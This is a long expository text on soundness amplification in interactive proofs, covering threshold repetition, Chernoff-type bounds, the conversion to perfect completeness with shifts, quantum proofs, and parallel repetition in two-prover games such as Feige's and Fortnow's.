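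A bound on pairs of copies rules this out, which a bound on single copies cannot do. The imaginary prover would make both copies in any given pair accept with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. By the product bound for unanimity, no prover can make two copies both accept with probability above (1/3)² = 1/9, so the imaginary prover does not exist.

The same reasoning applies to larger sets. For any set of j copies chosen before the protocol starts, the probability that all j accept is at most s^j, even if the prover is playing k copies and needs only a majority to accept. Otherwise another prover could face just those j copies, simulate the verifier in the other k − j by tossing the coins itself, and exceed the product bound. Goldreich's 2025 analysis uses this fact to reduce the majority rule to the unanimity rule.

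### Adding up over sets of copies

For soundness errors below 1/4, Goldreich gives a short argument. If at least half of the k copies accept, then there is some set of k/2 copies that all accept. (Take k to be even.) Each such set accepts with probability at most s^(k/2), and there are fewer than 2^k of them. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

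Pr[at least half accept] < 2^k × s^(k/2) = (4s)^(k/2)

This bound shrinks exponentially if s < 1/4. With s = 0.1 and ten copies, there are 252 sets of five, so the more exact bound is 252 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0025. A cheating prover that played each copy independently would succeed with probability about 0.0016, so the bound is not much larger than necessary.

With s = 1/3 the same sum is 252/243, which is more than 1 and so gives no useful bound on the probability. The sum counts an outcome with many acceptances once for every set of five acceptances it contains, and at larger values of s this overcounting outweighs the small probability that all five repetitions in a given set accept.

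Goldreich notes that raising the threshold makes the argument work for s = 1/3. If the verifier requires 66% of the copies to accept, the soundness bound becomes 2^k × (1/3)^(0.66k), which is less than 0.97^k. However, an honest prover with c = 1/3 passes only 66.7% of the copies on average. Because the threshold is so close to this average, the Chernoff bound guarantees a completeness error of one in a million only with about 155,000 copies or more. The argument proves that the error falls exponentially, but it is not a practical way to choose the number of copies.

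### The generalised Chernoff bound

To cover every error below 1/2, Goldreich uses a theorem that Alessandro Panconesi and Aravind Srinivasan published in 1997 in a paper on colouring the edges of graphs. The ordinary Chernoff bound assumes independent trials. The generalised version assumes only that, for every set of j trials, the probability that all j succeed is at most s^j. It reaches the same conclusion: for every θ > s,

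Pr[more than θk trials succeed] ≤ exp(−2(θ − s)²k)

The trials may depend on each other in any way that satisfies the condition. They may also have different individual bounds, in which case the product of the bounds replaces s^j in the condition and their average replaces s in the conclusion.

For s = 1/3 and the majority rule, a short proof gives a slightly stronger bound. After the protocol ends, we toss a fair coin for each copy and list the copies whose coins show heads. The proof bounds the probability that every listed copy accepted.

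- It is at most (2/3)^k. A list of j copies accepts with probability at most (1/3)^j. Each copy therefore contributes a factor of 1 if it is off the list and 1/3 if it is on it, and the average of these is 2/3.
- If at least half the copies accepted, then at most k/2 rejected, and the list misses all the rejecting copies with probability at least (1/2)^(k/2).

Hence Pr[at least half accept] × (1/2)^(k/2) ≤ (2/3)^k. Dividing gives

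Pr[at least half accept] ≤ (8/9)^(k/2)

The argument does not assume that the verdicts are independent. The coins for the list must be independent of the verdicts, which we can ensure because we, not the prover, toss them. For other values of s and θ, the same argument works with a suitably biased coin.

Now let the soundness error be 1/2 − d. Under the majority rule θ = 1/2, so θ − s = d, and the generalised bound becomes Goldreich's theorem:

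soundness error of the k-fold protocol ≤ exp(−2d²k)

The same bound holds for the completeness error if c is also at most 1/2 − d. If both errors start at 1/3, then d = 1/6 and 2d² = 1/18. With 250 copies, both errors are at most exp(−250/18) ≈ 0.00000093, just under one in a million. The argument with the list gives about 0.0000004 for the soundness error.

The next table gives the number of copies needed to bring exp(−2d²k) below one in a million when both errors of a single copy equal the value in the first column. The last column gives the number that a protocol with the same soundness error but perfect completeness needs under the unanimity rule.

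| Error of one copy | Copies under the majority rule | Copies under unanimity, if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 111 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 249 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 691 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 2,764 | 18 |
| 0.49 | 69,078 | 20 |

Tolerating honest failures can thus require many more copies. Near 1/2, halving d quadruples the number of copies under the majority rule but hardly changes it under unanimity. This alone makes perfect completeness worthwhile.

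The errors need not be equal, and one of them can exceed 1/2, as long as the gap g = 1 − c − s is positive. If the verifier puts the threshold θ midway between s and 1 − c, then θ is g/2 away from each, and both errors after k copies are at most exp(−g²k/2). In the two-ball test with the 5% failure rate, g = 0.45, so the verifier can keep both errors below one in a million by running 137 copies and requiring at least 100 right answers. If g shrinks like 1/n for claims of length n, the number of copies needed grows like n², so a polynomial-time verifier can still run them.

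### Is independent play the best strategy?

Goldreich's proof uses the generalised Chernoff bound to limit what a prover can achieve, without identifying the prover's best strategy. He conjectures that a prover maximises its chance of a majority by playing each copy as well as possible, independently of the others, but the proof does not rely on this. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Theodore Conrad and Moni Naor for pointing out that this belief is "not necessarily correct" and for suggesting the generalised bound instead, but he gives no counterexample.

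No counterexample exists, because the conjecture is true. *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions* (Molina, 2011), a master's thesis that Goldreich's note does not cite, proves it for every rule of the form "at least t of k". The proof also covers any monotone rule, meaning one under which an extra accepting copy never turns acceptance into rejection. Molina uses semidefinite programming, a method for optimising over matrices, but the result also follows from Goldreich's game tree if a single formula is changed.

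For probabilities p1, ..., pk, let F(p1, ..., pk) be the chance that at least t of k independent trials succeed when trial i succeeds with probability pi. In the unanimity case, F is the product of the pi. We now claim that the node (v1, ..., vk) of the combined tree has value F(val(v1), ..., val(vk)). The proof is again by induction from the leaves to the root.

1. At a leaf, every pi is 0 or 1, and F is 1 if at least t of them are 1. This matches the threshold rule.
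2. At a verifier node, the messages in different copies are independent. Since F is linear in each pi when the others are held fixed, the average of F over all combinations of messages equals F of the averages.
3. At a prover node, F never decreases when one of the pi increases. The prover therefore does best by choosing the message with the highest value in each copy, whatever the state of the others.

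For the rule "at least one of two", F(p, q) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If copy 1 moves to 0.2 or 0.8 and copy 2 moves to 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, then F is 0.2 at (0.2, 0), 0.8 at (0.8, 0), and 1 at the other two. The average is 0.75, which equals F(0.5, 0.5).

Under a threshold rule, the soundness error is therefore exactly the probability that at least t of k independent trials succeed, where each succeeds with probability s. For s = 1/3, the probability that a majority of 250 copies accepts a false claim is about 2 in 100 million, nearly fifty times smaller than Goldreich's bound. If the completeness and soundness errors are both 1/3, 193 copies are enough to bring both below one in a million. Babai and Moran treated Merlin's boards as independent trials, which gives the right answer for a single prover with unlimited computing power.

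The conjecture fails for quantum provers, which exchange quantum particles with the verifier instead of ordinary messages. Molina and Watrous (2011), in *Hedging bets with correlated quantum strategies*, describe tests in which a prover can offset the risk of losing one copy by its actions in another. In the example in Molina's thesis, the best strategy for a single copy wins with probability of about 0.85, so independent play wins at least one of two copies about 98% of the time. By acting on both particles together, the prover can win exactly one copy every time, although this lowers its average number of wins from about 1.7 to 1. The verifier therefore cannot assume independent play, but the generalised Chernoff bound doesn't require it. The bound requires only the product bound for unanimity, which earlier work by Gus Gutoski had shown to hold for quantum provers too. Molina (2020), in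 *Parallel repetition with a threshold in quantum interactive proofs*, combines the two results to show that a threshold midway between the two acceptance rates still works. The number of copies grows only in proportion to ln(1/e) for a target error e, which improves on a slightly larger number that Taylor Hornby had obtained in 2018.

### A threshold of 64 out of 128

The benchmark by Shu and colleagues, in which language-model agents play the prover, contains a protocol with a threshold rule. The protocol concerns a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that turns one string of bits into another. The prover claims that the circuit has at least 16T possible outputs, for a given number T, and the verifier has to distinguish this from the case of at most T outputs.

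The verifier creates 128 independent challenges, called lanes. In each lane, it draws random equations that any given output string satisfies with probability 1/(4T). The prover must supply an input for which the circuit's output satisfies these equations, and the verifier runs the circuit on that input to check. The public-coin test for graph non-isomorphism uses the same idea.

If the circuit has at most T outputs, some output satisfies the equations in a given lane with probability at most T × 1/(4T) = 1/4. If it has at least 16T outputs, an average of at least four satisfy them. That average alone does not guarantee a solution in a given lane, because it could come from a few lanes with many solutions. Because the equations treat any two outputs independently, Shu and colleagues can show that a solution exists with probability at least 4/5. Even a perfect prover therefore has to leave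 some lanes blank. Under unanimity it would need solutions in all 128 lanes, and the 4/5 bound guarantees this only with probability 0.8^128, which is less than one in a trillion.

The verifier accepts if at least 64 lanes succeed. The Chernoff bound gives

- completeness error ≤ exp(−2 × 128 × (0.8 − 0.5)²) = e^(−23.04), just under one in ten billion
- soundness error ≤ exp(−2 × 128 × (0.5 − 0.25)²) = e^(−16), about one in nine million

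The ordinary bound is enough for soundness here, even though the prover sees all 128 lanes at once. Only the verifier's random equations determine whether a lane has a solution, and whether one lane has a solution is independent of the others. Whatever its strategy, the prover cannot succeed in more lanes than have solutions.

The threshold of 64 favours honest provers because it is slightly below the midpoint between the two rates, which is about 67 lanes. This suits a benchmark in which each agent gets one attempt and every claim is true, because a failure should result from the agent's mistake rather than the verifier's random coins. The benchmark's graph non-isomorphism protocol, which has perfect completeness and uses the unanimity rule, needs only 24 lanes for a soundness error of 2^(−24), or about one in 17 million.

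## Can either error be removed entirely?

With enough copies and a suitable threshold, a verifier can make both errors as small as it likes, but not exactly zero. A different method removes the completeness error entirely. In *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems*, Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989) showed how to convert every interactive proof into one with perfect completeness, so that an honest prover of a true claim never fails. They also proved that zero soundness error, meaning that the verifier never accepts a false claim, is possible only for problems in NP, where every true claim has a short written proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time without tossing coins.

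### Shifting the coins

The conversion starts from a public-coin protocol in which the verifier tosses m coins in each of q rounds, or k = qm coins in total, and both errors are below 1/(3k). A majority vote over many copies can make the errors this small. Each added copy increases k and so lowers the 1/(3k) bound, but k grows only in proportion to the number of copies, while the error shrinks exponentially. For example, a protocol with 20 coin tosses and both errors at 1/3 meets the condition after 166 copies, when k is 3,320 and the error is below 1/9,960.

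A shift is a string of k bits that specifies which coins the players turn over. If the coins show 0110 and the shift is 0011, the players turn over the last two coins and get 0101. Different coin strings give different results under the same shift, so fair coins are still fair after shifting.

1. The prover sends k shifts, each k bits long.
2. The two parties play k copies of the original protocol side by side. In each round the verifier tosses only m coins, which serve for all the copies. In copy i, both parties turn over the coins that shift i marks for that round.
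3. The prover answers in every copy, and the next round begins.
4. After the last round, the verifier applies the original rule to each copy and accepts the claim if at least one copy accepts.

### Why true claims always pass

For a true claim and an honest prover of the original protocol that tosses no coins, the verifier's k coins determine the whole conversation, including the verdict. A coin string is bad if it leads the verifier to reject. Fewer than 1/(3k) of the 2^k strings are bad. The prover needs k shifts such that, for every string r the verifier might toss, at least one of the k shifted versions of r is not bad.

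To see that such shifts exist, imagine choosing them at random. For one fixed r, every shifted version is a uniformly random string, so all k of them are bad with probability below (1/(3k))^k. There are 2^k strings r to consider. The probability that the shifts fail for at least one of them is therefore less than

2^k × (1/(3k))^k = (2/(3k))^k

This is less than 1, so some choice of shifts works for every r. A prover with unlimited computing power can find these shifts, send them, and then play the original honest strategy in each copy, so the verifier accepts with certainty.

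With k = 20 and an error below 1/60, there are 1,048,576 coin strings and at most 17,476 of them are bad. Twenty random shifts fail with probability below (1/30)^20, or about 3 in 10^30. Four shifts would be enough, because 60^4 is larger than 2^20. If only one string were bad, any two different shifts would work, since they can't both turn the same r into that string.

The copies have to share their coins for this to work. If the verifier tossed separate coins for each of the twenty copies, it would be extremely unlikely but possible for all of them to receive bad strings, so the completeness error would still be above zero. With shared coins there are only 2^20 possible outcomes, few enough for the shifts to cover them all.

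### Why false claims rarely pass

Accepting when just one copy accepts would be too lenient if the original soundness error were large. Suppose the claim is false, and fix any prover strategy in the new protocol. The proof first bounds the probability that a particular copy i accepts.

A second prover can face the original verifier in a single run by simulating the k-copy prover. It obtains the k shifts from the simulated prover and records shift i. Whenever the real verifier sends m coins, the second prover inverts the ones that shift i marks and passes the result to the simulated prover. It gets back k answers and forwards only the one for copy i. In copy i, the simulated prover applies shift i again, which restores the real verifier's coins. The second prover therefore succeeds exactly when copy i accepts, and by the soundness of the original protocol this happens with probability below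 1/(3k).

The probability that at least one of the k copies accepts is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, which is less than k × 1/(3k) = 1/3. For k = 20, each copy accepts with probability below 1/60, so the sum is below 20/60.

A dishonest prover can choose its answer in copy 3 by looking at copy 7, or follow a different strategy in every copy. The bound for a single copy still holds, because the second prover simulates the whole k-copy prover, including any links between copies, and the original protocol is sound against every strategy. The sum of the copies' acceptance probabilities is also an upper bound on the chance that at least one accepts, however the copies depend on each other. The prover reaches this bound if no two copies ever accept on the same coins, but linking the copies gains it little. Twenty independent copies that each accept with probability 1/60 would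 produce at least one acceptance 28.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the sum.

Clemens Lautemann first used shifts in 1983, for randomised algorithms with no prover. There the set of coin strings that lead to acceptance is fixed, so one can count the coin strings directly. In an interactive proof of a false claim, the set depends on what the prover does, so Furer and colleagues bound each copy separately before adding the bounds.

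Zachos and Furer (1987), in *Probabilistic quantifiers vs. distrustful adversaries*, obtained perfect completeness for protocols with a bounded number of rounds. They wrote such a protocol as a chain of statements of the form "for most coin strings" and "there is an answer", and used shifts to replace each "for most" in turn with "for every". Each replacement makes the protocol longer, so the method fails if the number of rounds grows with the length of the claim. Goldreich, Mansour and Sipser (1987), in *Interactive proof systems*, removed this limit by shifting all the rounds together. Their second proof uses a protocol that lets the verifier pick a random element from a set that only the prover knows.

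### Perfect soundness leaves only written proofs

If a protocol has soundness error zero, the verifier never accepts a false claim, whatever its coin tosses and whatever the prover answers. A record of one accepted conversation, together with the verifier's coin tosses, is therefore a proof that the claim is true.

The record is short because the verifier runs in polynomial time. A reader can easily check it by recomputing each of the verifier's messages from the coins and the prover's earlier answers, and then recomputing the verdict. The prover can write the whole record alone and choose the coins itself, because no choice of coins makes the verifier accept a false claim. Every true claim has an accepting record as long as the verifier accepts it with probability above zero, so even a completeness error of 99% is small enough. The problem is therefore in NP.

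This argument works for both private and public coins. If the two-ball test had perfect soundness, even a staged film of the test would be a valid proof, as long as the film showed the coins.

Written proofs also have no soundness error, so requiring perfect soundness limits interactive proofs to exactly the problems that have ordinary written proofs, the class NP. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Goldreich notes in his primer that most researchers believe this class is strictly larger than NP.

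The protocol behind Shamir's theorem shows how allowing a small soundness error extends what can be proved. In its simplest version, the prover claims that a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Nobody knows how to write a short proof for every such formula. The two parties translate the formula into a polynomial that is zero for every assignment that makes the formula false and positive for every assignment that makes it true. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when the polynomial's values for all 2^n assignments of the n variables add up to zero. The parties calculate modulo a large prime to keep all numbers within a fixed range.

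The verifier cannot add up 2^n values, so the protocol removes one variable per round.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in the current variable, which gives the sum over all the later variables.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the total claimed so far.
3. The verifier picks a random number r and substitutes it for the variable. The polynomial's value at r becomes the new claimed total.

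After n rounds no sum is left, and the verifier evaluates the remaining expression itself. An honest prover passes every check. A dishonest one has to send a wrong polynomial at some point, and it goes undetected only if the verifier picks a random number at which the wrong and right polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. For a formula with 20 variables and 50 clauses of three variables each, the degree is at most 50 and a prime just above 10^30 is large enough. The soundness error is then at most 20 × 50/10^30, or 10^(−27), and a larger prime would reduce it but not to zero.

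This protocol extends to every problem that has an interactive proof, so it is a second way to get perfect completeness. However, its number of rounds grows with the number of variables, whereas the shifts add only one exchange to an existing protocol.

### What perfect completeness is worth

After the conversion, the verifier can use the unanimity rule, which needs fewer copies than a majority vote, without rejecting honest provers of true claims. A rejection also proves that either the claim is false or the prover didn't follow the protocol.

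But the conversion needs far more copies than an ordinary majority vote. The 20-toss protocol above needs 3,320 shifted copies of a game that consists of 166 copies, so the honest prover plays the original protocol 551,120 times. Even then, the soundness error is just below 1/3. A majority vote brings both errors below one in a million with 249 copies. Perfect completeness saves copies only when a protocol has it from the start, as the two-ball test does.

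Furer and colleagues point to another practical benefit of perfect completeness, which is that an honest prover passes even if the verifier's coins are biased or always show heads. Instead of ideal coins, real verifiers often use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. A completeness error calculated for ideal coins may not hold for such a string, but perfect completeness holds for every string.

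Soundness has no such protection, and the shifts can make it more fragile. Suppose a faulty generator can produce only twenty different strings and a dishonest prover knows them. In the original protocol, the prover may fail on all twenty. In the converted protocol with k = 20, it needs only one string, among all possible strings, on which it could succeed. It chooses twenty shifts, each turning a different one of the generator's strings into that string, and passes every time.

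The shifts also repair only failures caused by the verifier's coins. In the two-ball test in poor light, the honest prover errs at random one time in twenty, whatever the coins show, so no choice of shifts guarantees a right answer. Aaronson's *On perfect completeness for QMA* (2009) gives a similar example with a device that either always outputs 0 or outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the prover claims the device is random, the verifier can test this in a few tries with little error. But it can never be certain to accept a true claim, because a random device might output only zeros.

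### What it costs

The conversion requires public coins. In the soundness proof, the second prover must show the simulated prover the verifier's messages in all k copies. It can do this with public coins because the messages are the coins it has just received, with some of them turned over. If the coins were private, the messages would depend on tosses that the second prover cannot see, and the bound for a single copy would no longer follow.

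A private-coin protocol therefore has to go through Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion first, which adds rounds. Furer and colleagues note that the conversion can destroy perfect completeness, as it does for graph non-isomorphism. The shifts then have to restore it.

The honest prover also needs more computing power. To be certain that its shifts work, it has to consider all 2^k coin strings, which no real computer can do for k = 3,320. A weaker prover could choose the shifts at random and would almost always succeed, but the completeness error would be tiny instead of zero.

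Vadhan (2000), in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, argues that black-box conversions, which run the original prover and verifier without using knowledge of how they work inside, cannot avoid this extra work. He proves that no black-box conversion to public coins can preserve the complexity of the prover's strategy in general. He also argues that a black-box conversion to perfect completeness must add to the prover's work in the same way if, like the conversion with shifts, it works for verifiers of any computational complexity.

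The same obstacle affects protocols designed for practical use, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in time roughly proportional to the length of the claim. *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) adapts Vadhan's argument to show that, if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no general black-box method can make the verifier's coins public and keep such provers efficient.

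The extra exchange at the start, in which the prover sends the shifts, matters less. If the number of rounds is fixed, Babai's method for shortening public-coin games can absorb it, and Furer and colleagues note that a similar proof works for games with perfect completeness. For protocols with many rounds, Leshkowitz's *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* (2022) gives a single conversion that makes the coins public and the completeness perfect. If the original verifier tosses R coins, the number of rounds in the new protocol is at most proportional to R/log R, and the number of coins grows by only a constant factor.

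### Perfect completeness for quantum proofs

For quantum proofs, the question stayed open much longer. In the class QMA, the prover sends one quantum state and the verifier checks it on a quantum computer. Zachos and Furer had settled the classical version, in which the prover sends one ordinary message and the verifier tosses coins. But a quantum verifier's uncertainty comes from measurement, so there is no list of coin strings for shifts to cover.

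Aaronson showed that no black-box method could remove the completeness error in the quantum case. He imagined a device that rotates a quantum bit by an unknown angle, which is either 0 or between 1 and 2 radians, and a prover who claims that the angle isn't 0. A verifier can check this claim with a small error. For perfect completeness, however, its acceptance probability would have to be exactly 1 for every angle between 1 and 2 and at most 1/2 at 0. This probability is the largest of several analytic functions of the angle, so one of them would have to equal 1 on some interval and yet be at most 1/2 at 0. This is impossible because an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere.

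*QMA has perfect completeness*, a September 2026 preprint by Grewal and Rudolph, avoids this obstacle by using the verifier's internal structure. They first rebuild the verifier from a few standard operations whose matrices contain only simple fractions. Let A be twice the matrix that determines the verifier's acceptance probabilities. If the claim is true, A stretches some vector by a factor of at least 4/3. If it is false, A shrinks every vector to at most 2/3 of its length.

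For a true claim, the prover picks a starting state and sends a quantum record of A acting on it repeatedly. The prover also sends an exact fraction that lets the verifier scale the last state back to the first, closing the record into a loop. The verifier tests whether the loop closes, and an honest record always passes. If the claim is false, every step shrinks the state, so no record can form a loop, and the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/576. Because completeness is perfect, the verifier can repeat the test under the unanimity rule, and about 8,000 repetitions bring the soundness error below one in a million. Grewal and Rudolph disclose that a generative AI system proposed the core argument, which they verified and simplified.

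## Why can parallel repetition fail with two or more provers?

In a multi-prover interactive proof, introduced by Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson, the verifier questions two or more provers that cannot communicate during the protocol. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare this to police questioning two suspects in separate rooms so that neither can adapt to what the other says. Checking the provers' answers against each other makes the verifier much more powerful. With two provers, it can check in polynomial time any claim that has a written proof of up to exponential length.

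In the simplest case there are two provers, Alice and Bob, and one round.

1. The verifier draws a pair of questions (x, y) from a fixed distribution and sends x to Alice and y to Bob.
2. Alice answers after seeing only x, and Bob answers after seeing only y.
3. The verifier applies a fixed rule to the two questions and the two answers, and accepts or rejects.

Alice and Bob know the rules and can agree on a strategy beforehand. The value of the game is their best chance of making the verifier accept, as with a single prover. But unlike with a single prover, k parallel copies of a game with value s can have a value much higher than s^k.

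### Feige's game

Uriel Feige published the standard example in 1991. The verifier sends one random bit to Alice and another to Bob. Each replies with a name and a bit, such as "Alice, 0", which means Alice received a 0. They win if their replies are identical and true.

Alice and Bob can win half the time if Alice always names herself and gives her own bit while Bob always replies "Alice, 0". They then win whenever Alice receives a 0.

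They cannot do better. As with a single prover, we can assume that their strategies are deterministic. Whenever they win, both name the same prover, so that prover has named itself. By symmetry, we can suppose that this prover is Alice, and that she replies "Alice, v" when she receives some bit v. Bob's bit determines his reply. If he replies "Alice, v", they lose when Alice's bit is not v, because the reply is false. If he replies anything else, they lose when Alice's bit is v, because the replies differ. Whatever bit Bob receives, they lose for at least one of Alice's two bits, so the value of the game is 1/2.

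The verifier now plays two copies in parallel, sending the bits x1 and x2 to Alice and y1 and y2 to Bob. Alice and Bob agree to name Alice in copy 1 and Bob in copy 2, and they reply as follows.

| | Reply in copy 1 | Reply in copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice, x1 | Bob, x1 |
| Bob | Alice, y2 | Bob, y2 |

In copy 1 Alice tells the truth about her own bit, and Bob guesses that it equals his second bit. In copy 2 Bob tells the truth about his own bit, and Alice guesses that it equals her first bit. Both guesses are right if x1 = y2, and both are wrong otherwise. Alice and Bob therefore win both copies with probability 1/2, not 1/4. They can't do better, because to win both copies they must win copy 1.

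Alice and Bob still win each copy only half the time. If they played the copies independently, they would win both with probability 1/4, exactly one with probability 1/2 and neither with probability 1/4. With the strategy in the table, they win both or neither, each with probability 1/2. The average number of wins is 1 in either case, but the unanimity rule requires them to win both copies, so they gain by winning or losing both together.

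With more copies, Alice and Bob can group them in pairs and use this strategy on each pair. For an even number k of copies, they win all of them with probability 2^(−k/2). For forty copies, that is about one in a million, whereas a single prover in a game of value 1/2 would have about a one in a trillion chance.

A counting argument shows that Alice and Bob can't do much better than 2^(−k/2). If the replies name Alice in at least half the copies, Bob has to guess at least k/2 of her bits, so they win this way with probability at most 2^(−k/2). Otherwise Alice has to guess more than k/2 of Bob's bits, which adds at most half that probability. Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues (2025) remove the extra half in *Guess Your Neighbor's Input* and show that the value is exactly 2^(−k/2) for every even k.

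Odd numbers of copies are less regular. With three copies, playing one pair jointly and the third copy separately wins with probability 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues found a strategy that wins with probability 5/16. It wins the first two copies less often, but whenever it wins both, it also wins the third. They confirmed by an exhaustive computer search that no strategy does better.

### Where the single-prover proof breaks down

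A single prover can choose the best answer at each node of the game tree, so the value of a one-round game is

the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over all answers]

The maximum is inside the average, so the prover can maximise each copy's factor separately, which gives the product rule s^k.

Alice doesn't know which node she has reached. If she receives a 0, Bob may have received a 0 or a 1, and she has to give the same reply in both cases. The provers must therefore settle on complete strategies in advance, and the value of their game is

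the maximum over all pairs of strategies of [the average over (x, y)]

Here the maximum is outside the average, so it can't be taken separately for each copy. In two copies of Feige's game, Alice can receive four different pairs of bits and has sixteen possible pairs of replies to each, which gives her 16^4 = 65,536 strategies. Only 256 of them play the copies separately, using x1 only for copy 1 and x2 only for copy 2. The product rule would hold only if none of the other strategies did better, but the strategy in the table does better by having Alice use x1 for both copies.

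The single prover correlated the outcomes of two copies by deliberately giving some wrong answers, so it won copy 1 less often. Alice and Bob can correlate the outcomes and still win each copy as often as they would if they played it separately.

The verifier could restore the product rule by giving each copy to a new pair of provers, but for k copies it would need 2k provers that cannot communicate.

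Sequential repetition also restores it, by the same argument as for a single prover. Once run 1 is fixed, Alice's reply in run 2 depends only on her new question and Bob's only on his, so they pass run 2 with probability at most s. This holds even if Alice and Bob meet between runs and tell each other everything. In Feige's game they can't use the joint strategy, because Bob must reply in run 1 before he receives y2.

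Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia (2021) note in *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* that sequential repetition reduces the soundness error in most models of computation, but parallel repetition can fail even with a single prover if the prover's computing power is limited.

### The early belief in the product rule

Researchers at first assumed that the product rule held. In a 1988 conference paper, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser claimed that every single-prover proof could be turned into a two-prover proof with one round, and every multi-prover proof into a three-prover proof with two rounds. They reduced the error by parallel repetition, assuming that the copies would behave independently as long as the provers could not communicate. In the later version of the paper, they call this assumption "fallacious" and give a counterexample from Fortnow's 1989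 doctoral thesis.

In Fortnow's game, the verifier sends Alice a random bit a and Bob a random bit b. Alice replies with a bit c and Bob with a bit d. The verifier accepts if exactly one of the statements "a or c is 1" and "b or d is 1" is true.

A prover that receives a 1 makes a true statement whatever it replies, while its reply to a 0 determines whether the statement is true. The best strategy wins half the time. For example, if Alice always replies 1 and Bob always replies 0, they win whenever Bob receives a 0.

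In two parallel copies, each prover replies with two zeros if it receives two zeros, and with two ones otherwise. Its two statements are then both false with probability 1/4 and both true with probability 3/4. The verifier accepts both copies if one prover's statements are false and the other's are true. This happens with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, whereas the product rule would give 1/4. As in Feige's game, the provers always win both copies or neither.

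The value of Fortnow's game still falls exponentially with the number of copies. Alice and Bob lose any copy in which they both receive a 1, so they win k copies with probability at most (3/4)^k. Fortnow and colleagues found no game without such a decrease, but they could not prove that it always occurs. Other researchers later showed that every multi-prover proof has an equivalent one-round, two-prover proof with exponentially small error. Their proof relied on special properties of one protocol, so it left the general question about parallel repetition open.

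### Raz's theorem

Oleg Verbitsky showed in 1994 that if a game has a value below 1, the value of k parallel copies tends to 0 as k grows. In 1995, Ran Raz proved that for two provers this value falls exponentially.

Write the value of one copy as 1 − d, so that the verifier catches the provers with probability at least d, and let L be the length of the answers in bits. As Rao (2010), in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, states the theorem, there is a universal constant α > 0 such that

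value of k copies ≤ (1 − d/2)^(α d^32 k/L)

The exponent is proportional to k, so each additional copy lowers the bound by the same factor, but that factor can be extremely close to 1. To reach a fixed target, the verifier needs a number of copies proportional to L/d^33, whereas with a single prover it needs a number proportional to 1/d. If d = 0.01, L/d^33 is 10^66 × L.

The proof, in the simplified form that Rao describes, supposes that Alice and Bob have a good strategy for k copies. Let S be a small set of copies, and suppose that the probability that they win every copy in S isn't too small. The main step is to show that there is another copy that they win with probability at most 1 − d/2, even given that they have won every copy in S. One can then add this copy to S and repeat the argument, and each addition lowers the probability that they win every copy in S.

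If there were no such copy, Alice and Bob could win a single copy more often than is possible. They would use the verifier's real questions for some copy i outside S, invent the questions for the other copies, and answer according to their k-copy strategy. The invented questions must look like those in a game where the provers have won every copy in S, and Alice and Bob must produce them without communicating, although each sees only one of the real questions.

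Alice and Bob use random bits they agreed on beforehand to choose, with high probability, the same record. The record contains both questions of every copy in S, at least one question of every other copy, and Alice's answers in S. Given the record and the wins in S, Alice's missing questions are independent of Bob's, so each can fill in their own.

The bound depends on the answer length L because the argument fixes Alice's answers in S. These answers take up to L bits per copy, and fixing them makes the event the argument conditions on less likely. Feige and Verbitsky showed that the dependence on L is almost optimal.

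In Feige's game, winning copy 1 guarantees a win in copy 2. Raz's theorem allows this, but it shows that the provers cannot keep adding copies that they are certain to win whenever they win the earlier ones. In *Parallel Repetition From Fortification*, Moshkovitz describes such copies as repetitions that do not count, because the provers are certain to win them once they have won others.

### Better rates

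Thomas Holenstein simplified Raz's proof in 2007 and replaced d^32 by d². Rao removed the answer length from the bound for projection games, in which one prover's answer determines the only answer the verifier can accept from the other. For example, the verifier may ask Bob for the values of all the variables in one condition of a logical formula and Alice for the value of one of those variables. The verifier accepts only if Bob's values satisfy the condition and Alice's value agrees with his. Irit Dinur and David Steurer improved the bound for projection games with a small value s.

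| Result | Games | Bound for k copies | Copies needed if d is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | All two-prover games | (1 − d/2)^(α d^32 k/L) | About 9 billion times as many |
| Holenstein | All two-prover games | (1 − d/2)^(α d² k/L) | About 8 times as many |
| Rao | Projection games | (1 − d/2)^(α d k) | About 4 times as many |
| Dinur and Steurer | Projection games | (2√s)^k | Useful only if s < 1/4 |

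The constant α is not the same in every row. The last bound matters because the others stop improving when the value of one copy is already small. If s = 0.01, the product rule would give 0.01^k and Dinur and Steurer's bound is 0.2^k, whereas the base in Rao's bound never falls below 1/2.

These rates matter in the study of approximation algorithms. The PCP theorem gives an efficient way to turn a logical formula into a two-prover game that has value 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.99 if it isn't. Parallel repetition widens this gap without adding provers or rounds, and many proofs that a problem is hard to solve even approximately start from the repeated game. However, Moshkovitz points out that k copies raise the size of the game to the k-th power, so researchers mostly use a constant number of copies, and a slow rate then limits how small they can make the error.

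Rao also gives a bound for the threshold rule. For any constant δ > 0, the probability of winning more than a fraction 1 − d + δ of the copies falls exponentially with k, although more slowly than in the single-prover case. The generalised Chernoff bound used for a single prover doesn't apply here, because it requires that any two copies both succeed with probability at most s², and in Feige's game they can both succeed with probability s.

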